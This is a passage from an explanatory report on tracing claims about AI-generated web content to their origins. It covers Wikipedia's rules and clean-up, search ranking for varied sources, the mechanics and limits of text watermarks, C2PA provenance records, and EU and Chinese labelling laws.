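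If the trail stops at an unfamiliar publisher, the reader can ask who would answer for an error. A model can't, because it makes mistakes without intent or awareness, as *New sources of inaccuracy* explains. Harvard Chan School's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* advises checking a news site's "About" page for its owner, leadership and ethical practices. This catches anonymous content farms that make no effort to hide, but it is vertical reading, which means judging a site by its own pages, and anyone can fill in an "About" page. Some of the sites that He and Govindan found even had invented authors with portraits.

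A named author isn't enough reason to trust a page either. Yhuel's article gives its author's name and job title, at a company readers can contact, but still repeats the invented update. How a publisher responds to a mistake is better evidence. The *Guardian* printed a correction about Jarre. LeadAdvisors later changed the date on its page to 19 March 2026 but kept the same three ranking factors.

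### Dates and odd mistakes

Publication dates show which pages could have copied from which. A reader can also limit a search to pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which removes nearly all generated text. This works for old claims, such as a quote attributed to Einstein, but not for recent news. It also doesn't remove older circular sourcing, as when newspapers copied the invented nickname "Brazilian aardvark" from Wikipedia, which then cited them as evidence for it. How much the date limit helps ordinary readers is unknown.

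Page dates can mislead. The vsury post sits in the blog's archive for September 2025 but describes effects "months later". A search engine that goes by LeadAdvisors' new date could place the page six months after the events it describes. The age of a site is also a poor guide to the age of its text, as with CGS.org. A saved copy in the Internet Archive is better evidence, because the Archive records when it made the copy and the publisher can't change that date.

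Scholars who edit ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from the same copy. The mistake has to be unusual, because many scribes independently made the common ones, such as skipping a line.

Readers can use this method on the web before they know whether a claim is true, because the shared detail doesn't have to be the claim itself. University library guides provide a harmless example. Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit* advises students in Michigan to look up sources in "UMD Discover", a search tool at the University of Maryland. It also refers to a mix-up about a Texas A&M tradition that the page doesn't mention anywhere else. Brandeis' *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation* contains most of the same sentences without those slips. The University of Geneva's *Assess GenAI output using "lateral reading"* credits Maryland's libraries, whose licence allows others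 to adapt the text. The advice is sensible, but a student who found it on all three sites would still have only Maryland's opinion.

Ray in effect tested this method in January 2026, when she published a generated article about another non-existent Google update and added that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews were repeating the update as fact, and when she asked about the pizza, they gave an answer about that too. Any page that mentions the pizza must derive from her article. She deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

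The method can miss a connection. A post by Frostbite Marketing also describes a September 2025 core update, but with a different list of targets and a quotation from a Google announcement of 5 September that doesn't appear in Google's log. It shares no odd detail with the other four, so a careful reader might count it as independent confirmation. Perhaps a person or a model started with only the claim that an update had happened and made up the rest.

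### Asking someone who would know

Asking a person or consulting a record off the web can settle questions that more searching can't. eSchool News' *Helping students evaluate AI-generated content* (2025) recommends print, databases and librarians. The BBC reporter who asked collectors and curators about the toaster, and the people who asked primary sources about the Casio watch, got better answers than the web had. A reader could have checked a claim about Google with one message to someone with Ray's experience.

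Experts read the web too, so it helps to ask how they know. Ray's reason was good because it didn't depend on any page. If the update were real, she would have expected messages about it, and she hadn't received any. Ordinary readers can reason the same way about big events. School Library Journal's *AI-Generated Video and Media Literacy* gives the example of videos showing the Eiffel Tower on fire, which no news organisation had reported. A lack of coverage is much weaker evidence against a local story or a minor study, which reporters might ignore even if it were true.

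### Whether people can spot generated text

Most people can't reliably recognise AI-written text, so discarding the pages that look AI-written is not a dependable way to save time on these checks. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) asked people whether a person or a model had written profiles, such as those on dating sites. They were right about half the time. They relied on poor clues, treating mentions of family or the word "I" as signs of a human author.

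Using chatbots often for writing seems to make people much better at recognising AI text. In 2025 Jenna Russell and Marzena Karpinska, who also worked on the newspaper study, reported with Mohit Iyyer that the majority vote of five such frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. That accuracy may not hold for one person skimming a search result, and newer models' text may be harder to recognise.

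Spotting false claims and spotting AI-written text are separate skills. According to *The Verification Crisis* (2026), people's accuracy at detecting fake news fell by 10.2 percentage points as they saw more of it, while their ability to tell whether a text came from AI stayed the same. A reader who discarded every AI-written page would lose some accurate ones and still have to check the rest.

### The risk of trusting nothing

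Warnings about AI-generated text can make people doubt accurate pages too. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. Its effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, so people didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue". The experiments tested labels on single headlines, so a general warning about the web might have a larger or smaller effect.

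Teaching can have the same side effect. In the Italian trial, the inoculation video made students doubt sound science. Sundin interviewed Swedes in their late teens and found that many thought being critical meant being sceptical or even cynical, and believing only what they had seen themselves. He points out that this leaves them judging content on subjects they know little about, without help from anyone who knows more. Kernohan worries that people who decide they can trust nothing will rely on what their friends say at the pub.

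In the Google example, a reader who had become suspicious of everything would have correctly rejected the "Perspective" update but also wrongly rejected the August spam update, which was real and may have explained the lost visitors. Tracing the claims gave the right answer about both updates because it ended at a record the reader had reason to believe. Sundin argues that teachers should therefore discuss which sources deserve trust, and why, as well as how to doubt sources.

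### What libraries and schools teach

*Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine* (Yang and Lackie, 2026) surveyed 80 library web pages on AI and found more than a dozen schemes for evaluating information, including CRAAP, SIFT and ROBOT. It suggests evaluating the AI tool, its claims and its sources. A reader can also check whether those sources are independent of one another.

The University of Maryland's text has the same gap. The versions at Kalamazoo and Brandeis teach students to ask "Who can confirm this information?" instead of "Who's behind this information?" They tell students to break an answer into separate claims, which is good advice, and then look for each claim on Google or Wikipedia. Brandeis adds that the confirming source should be "human-created", but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Both guides also suggest using Google Scholar to find out whether something exists,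 although Google Scholar can create records for papers that nobody wrote. Opening the paper itself on the journal's site is safer. Maryland has a newer version of *Assess Content*, but parts of Brandeis's copy still describe AI "as of summer 2023".

School guidance from Edutopia teaches that "credibility comes from corroboration", which would have misled the website owner. It also has students ask who originally published a claim, which would have helped.

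The Wake Forest course matches the evidence most closely. Its librarians have moved from judging sources towards judging claims, and they teach students to trace claims and quotations to their origin. They have noticed that students sometimes think reading Google's AI summary counts as reading laterally, though the summary often comes from the page they are checking. The librarians also tried a long prompt by Caulfield that has a chatbot do the checking, and got different verdicts on the same claim. They can cover this because they teach a credit course, which had nearly 320 students last year. Most library teaching has to fit into a few steps and an acronym, whereas the best SIFT courses Caulfield has seen took about seven hours.

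## What Wikipedia, search engines, publishers and lawmakers can do

Tracing a claim to its origin can take longer than reading the article that contains it, and each reader has to repeat the work. Encyclopedias, search engines and publishers could do some of it once for everybody, and a few have begun. Most of their measures so far identify AI-written text, which helps people who want to avoid it. Only a few help readers notice when two pages took a claim from the same source, which can happen whether people or models wrote them.

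### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

In August 2025 English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete articles that somebody had pasted in from a chatbot without reading them. Deleting an article usually takes about a week of discussion, but an administrator can now delete one immediately if it contains words meant for the chatbot's user (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"), references to works that don't exist, or citations unrelated to the subject.

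In March 2026 the editors voted 44 to 2 for a broader guideline that bans using language models to write or rewrite article text. Editors may still ask a model for basic corrections to their own prose, if they check the ones they accept and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know both languages well enough to check the translation.

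The deletion rule is easier to apply than the guideline. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, but either a model or a person could have written a smooth paragraph. Under the guideline, editors can't punish a colleague for style alone, so they have to check whether the text agrees with its sources, which takes much longer than generating the text.

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group formed in December 2023, does much of this work. It keeps a public list of the signs of AI writing, tags suspicious articles and checks their references. One of its early finds was an article of about 2,000 words on an Ottoman fortress that never existed.

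Sage Ross told a panel at Wiki Education that editors used to decide how far to trust newcomers by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject. AI can now help a newcomer do both. Ross also said that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles a target for people with something to promote. A reader who asks a chatbot about such a subject and then checks Wikipedia may find the same planted claim in both places.

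It is unclear how much generated text the ban has kept out, and some that was added earlier still causes problems. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that the detector sometimes flagged her students' work because of generated text already in the articles they were editing.

The ban makes Wikipedia slightly more independent of chatbots. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so an encyclopedia written by people is more likely than one written by AI to disagree with a chatbot when the chatbot is wrong. But chatbots also learn from Wikipedia and will repeat its errors, whoever made them. An editor can also follow the guideline, write every word by hand, and still take the facts from an AI-generated news site.

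### The French clean-up and browser warning

French volunteers are working on Wikipedia's footnotes instead of its text. French Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites that journalists at Next list as mostly AI-generated. Next and Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, plan to clear references to 31 of these sites during the 31 days of December 2026, according to LaLIST.

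The clean-up began only days ago, so it has no results yet. At about 14 references per site, 31 sites account for some 430 references, or 1.4% of the total. The volunteers will remove more than that if they start with the sites that Wikipedia cites most. Clearing all 2,187 sites at one a day would take six years, and people add new references to generated sites every day. The partners therefore also want to stop people from adding such references, which would take far less work than removing them afterwards.

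Wrongly blocking a site is a serious error. The best evidence of the list's accuracy is a 2025 check by Wikipedia's volunteers, who found no false positives among just over 800 sites. If that sample had been random, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.4%, or about 75 sites on a list of nearly 20,000. But the check covered sites that Wikipedia already cited, at a time when the list was much shorter, and the two partners reported the result themselves. Next's journalists have since added thousands of sites, partly from reader reports, and may have made more mistakes in doing so.

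Readers can use the same list through Next's free extension for Firefox, Chrome and similar browsers, which warns them when they open a listed site. Truong explains that probably nobody has checked the articles on these sites, so facts that a model invented may have gone straight onto the page. The warning applies to the whole site, so it doesn't show whether a particular article is accurate. The extension also misses sites that nobody has reported yet, and a new web address costs only a few euros.

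Even so, the clean-up can restore some independence. If a footnote cites a generated site that rewrote a newspaper's story, an editor can cite the newspaper instead, so readers can reach the original reporting. If the editor can't find an original, they can delete the statement so that Wikipedia no longer looks like a second source for it, although pages that have already copied it from Wikipedia will keep it.

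### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Google's spam policies, revised in March 2024, forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help visitors, whether software or people write them. The policies also forbid buying an expired web address and filling it with poor content to profit from its old reputation. This may have happened to CGS.org, which once belonged to a non-profit.

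Google enforces these rules with automatic systems, which it improves in occasional "spam updates", and with staff who can demote a site or remove it from the results. The August 2025 spam update took almost four weeks to roll out. In April 2024 Google said that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but outsiders can't repeat the company's measurement.

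The French audience figures suggest that many generated pages still reached readers after this enforcement. In October 2025, just after that update ended, popular generated news sites still got most of their visits from Google, and six months later such sites were reaching even more people.

Some of these sites may not have broken Google's rules, because Google doesn't forbid generated text as such. Publishers can use a model to write helpful pages and stay in the results. That policy is reasonable for people looking for an accurate answer, since some generated pages are good, but it doesn't protect people who check a claim by counting the pages that agree.

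Google could also make more use of what it knows about who owns sites. Since 2019 it has usually shown no more than two results from one site near the top of a page, but an owner with many sites can get around this limit. In the case that He and Govindan found, one owner had eighteen sites, and the advertising income from all of them went to the same Google account, so Google had the information it needed to treat them as one publisher.

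### Ranking for different origins

Search engines mainly rank each page by how well it answers the query, so the second result can be a copy of the first. Yu and colleagues showed how generated pages can crowd out the originals. They propose "defensive ranking", which would score pages for relevance, accuracy and provenance together, but they didn't give a formula or test it.

An older method shows how it might work. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance in 1998 to keep search results from repeating themselves. The engine picks the most relevant page first. It then gives every remaining page a new score and picks the highest:

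score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest page already chosen

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first result is a newspaper's report. A generated rewrite of that report has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to it of 0.9. A second newspaper's own report uses fewer of the query's words, so its relevance is only 0.70, but its similarity to the first result is 0.3. The rewrite scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.346. The second newspaper's report scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40, so it comes next.

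This works as long as copies resemble the original. If a model rewords the first report until the similarity drops to 0.5, the rewrite scores 0.616 − 0.15 = 0.466 and ranks second. The method can also lower the scores of the pages a checker most needs, since two reporters who independently confirm the same facts will write similar articles.

A better measure would use the unusual details that pages share, as scholars use shared mistakes in manuscripts. A search engine could group such pages and show them as one result with several copies, with the earliest first. The small-website owner who searched for Google's "Perspective" update would then have seen one source for "Fresh Perspective Value" instead of several. A search engine can do this much more easily than a reader, because it has a copy of every page and a record of when it first found each one.

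Yu and colleagues also want search engines to filter pages before adding them to the index, the stored copy of the web that an engine searches. One filter would measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, because generated text tends to be unsurprising. The detector Binoculars uses the same idea, and it has missed sites written by newer models and flagged a site that published the Bible as AI-written.

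Another filter would use a "provenance graph", a map of which pages draw on which, to flag pages that read fluently but credit few sources. This is closer to what a cross-checker needs, and it would catch many content farms. But it could also flag the first-hand reporting a checker hopes to find, since a reporter describing a council meeting they attended may not cite anything either. A search engine would need some other sign of first-hand work, such as a real person's byline.

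Filtering out everything that a model wrote would make a search engine's sources more varied, but it would also make some of its results less useful. In the NAVER researchers' experiment, the well-made generated articles contained the right answer more often than the real pages they came from. The engine could avoid this choice by keeping a good summary and showing the reader which pages it summarises.

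### How a text watermark works

Detectors can only estimate whether a model wrote a text, but a company that runs a model can mark the text as the model produces it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several candidates. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and others, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The sorting changes with every token, so a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone who has the key can repeat the sorting and count the favoured tokens to check for the mark.

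People who don't know the key will use favoured words only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text exceeds that number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step, and g is the number of favoured words in the text. The number expected by chance is γT, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. For a text of 200 words with γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, about 7.1. If the text has 130 favoured words, z = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

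The same formula shows what weakens the signal. The last column gives roughly how often an unmarked text would score as high.

| Text | Favoured words | z | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 words | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |
| 200 words | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 100 words | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 words, a quarter of them replaced afterwards | 117 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 |
| 200 words, half of which the model couldn't vary | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
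| 200 words, every one replaced | 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Replacing a quarter of the words leaves only about 56% of the tests intact (0.75 × 0.75), because each test depends on both a word and the one before it. A replacement word is favoured only by chance, and so is the word after it, because the software used the original word to sort the vocabulary.

The fifth row matters to people who check facts because names, dates and figures carry little of the watermark's signal. Most of it has to come from the surrounding prose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". The model has no choice of word there, so the software can't leave a mark.

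Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, using a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to pick one. This method instead computes the number from a key and the preceding words. It doesn't favour any words, and the choices still look random, but someone with the key can test whether the text matches it.

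OpenAI followed in October with a watermark called textGrain. In its tests on texts about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (some 150 words) and 95% of passages of 400 tokens, with a target of 1% false positives. It performed much worse on mathematical text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

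### What a missing watermark means

Text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Anyone running an open model, whose files are free to download, uses their own software to choose the words and can leave out the watermarking step. OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text outside the European Union by default, and developers who connect to its models have to turn the watermark on. Anthropic decided to watermark text everywhere because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. A content farm can also use a second model to reword watermarked text.

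Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pages are generated, close to the estimate for the open web in August 2026, and that half of these come from models that mark their text. If a checker has every company's detector, and the detectors find 80% of the marked text and wrongly flag 1% of human pages, they would flag 96 generated pages and about 8 human ones. About 93% of the flagged pages would then be generated. Of the 896 pages not flagged, 144 would be generated, or 16%, compared with 24% of all the pages.

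If the publishers change a quarter of the words, the detectors find only 17% of the marked text, or about 20 pages. In that case, 73% of flagged pages and 23% of unflagged pages are AI-generated, so a checker learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

Ordinary readers can't run such a test yet. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because it worries about missed marks and false alarms. In August Anthropic promised a detector for developers but was still working out the details. Each company's detector recognises only marks made with that company's key, so a checker would have to try each detector in turn. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five criteria for judging marking methods, including resistance to editing, resistance to forgery, and a single detection method that works for every provider.

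Platforms are relying on other signals. LinkedIn is testing a button that says "seems like AI slop", and the newsletter platform Substack has built in Pangram's AI detector, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

Another limit is that even a perfect watermark would show only who wrote the words, not how much of the thinking came from a model. If a journalist writes an original report in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries the mark because Claude chose every word, but the report is still first-hand evidence. If ten people each write an article from the same press release, the articles carry no mark, but together they count as only one source.

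### Signed provenance records

Companies can attach a provenance record to images, sound and other files, giving checkable information about who made the file and with what tools. The main standard is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it, and Anthropic attaches these records to the image files Claude produces.

When a program saves the file, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It signs the hash and the record with a private key that only the program's maker holds. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture since, the hashes don't match. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry, so the record can trace the picture from the camera to the published version.

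The record is stored alongside the picture, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites strip such data from uploads. OpenAI therefore also puts invisible watermarks in its images, so that a signal remains if the record is lost. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) encourages search engines and platforms to preserve the marks but doesn't require them to.

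Unlike watermarks, records can help show whether sources are independent, because they describe a particular file's history. If two news sites show a picture of a fire and both pictures carry the same camera's signature and time, the sites are relying on one witness. If the signatures come from different cameras, there were probably two witnesses, unless someone staged the scene or photographed a screen.

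Text benefits much less, because people copy the words without the file. Old material has no records either, so the lack of one on the supposedly Victorian portrait of Alan MacMasters would not have exposed the hoax.

### The European Union's labelling law

Companies began marking text in 2026 largely because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed several other parts of the Act but left this date unchanged, as the law firm Cobalt explains. Only providers of AI systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output.

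The law places separate duties on the companies that provide AI systems and on those who publish with them. Providers must mark generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. This rule does not cover source code, very short strings or help with standard editing. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

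Publishers must tell readers when a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. This duty doesn't apply if people have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can change or reject the text on its merits, which includes checking the facts and the reliability of the sources.

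A French site that publishes AI-generated political news without human review must label it. Inventing an author with a portrait wouldn't exempt the site, since an invented person can't hold legal responsibility. A site with AI-generated recipes probably needs no visible label, because recipes aren't a matter of public interest. Articles published before 2 August don't need one either. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

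It is too early to say how many publishers comply. Russell and colleagues read flagged articles from American newspapers and found that hardly any of the newspapers had disclosed their use of AI in the summer of 2025, before the law applied. An authority that suspects a site can't easily prove that nobody reviewed an article, and a publisher who wants to avoid the label can say that somebody did.

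The exemption makes sense if the aim is to warn people about unchecked text, because an editor who checks an article's substance may catch an invented fact. But review does not make a source independent. Ten editors can each review a rewrite of the same agency report, find that it matches the agency's version, and publish it without a label. A reader who assumes unlabelled pages are independent would count ten sources where there is only one.

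### China's labelling rules

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of mark on AI-generated content. One must be visible to people, which for text means words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. The other is hidden in the file's data and includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

The Chinese rules require more of platforms than the European ones do. When a user posts something, the platform must check for the hidden mark and, if it finds one, label the post as generated. If there is no mark, the platform labels the post as possibly generated when the user says AI produced it, or as suspected of being generated when only other traces suggest AI. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge the marks. However, a user can ask a provider for a version without the visible label. The provider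 must then explain the user's duty to label it and keep a record for at least six months.

Unlike a simple yes or no, these grades show readers how strong the evidence is, but they still describe only how a text was made. A reference number could in principle also show that two posts contain the same output, but a publisher who asks the model for ten versions will get ten numbers. The system also depends on providers cooperating, and text from a foreign or private model may reach a platform unmarked.

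### What publishers can do about sources

Publishers can link to the place where the writer learned of a claim, information that no mark on the text contains. If each writer in Lewis Arredondo's food additive example had linked to the page they worked from, the student could have gone from the blog to the press release in three clicks and seen who paid for the study. Neither the European nor the Chinese labelling rules require such a link.

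Some publishers have commercial reasons not to link to their sources. A publisher that makes money from visitors doesn't want to send them to a competitor, and a content farm that admitted to rewriting someone else's story would show readers that they don't need its version. Search engines could change this by ranking a page higher when it names its source and the source contains the claim. They would have to check the source, since anyone can link to a respectable page that doesn't contain the claim.

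Academic journals already require references, so their problem is easier to solve. A submission system can look up every reference automatically and ask the author for a copy of any work it can't find. The lookup should use the register of the journal that supposedly published the work, because an earlier false reference may have created a record in Google Scholar. The system would miss some genuine old books, so an editor would have to check those by hand.

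This would remove most invented references before they could spread to other papers. It wouldn't reveal a network like the one Greenberg mapped, in which every reference was real but almost all of the support came from one laboratory. To detect that, a journal would have to ask authors to mark which cited works contain original data on the claim. Reviewers could then see whether a paragraph with twelve references rests on twelve experiments or on one.
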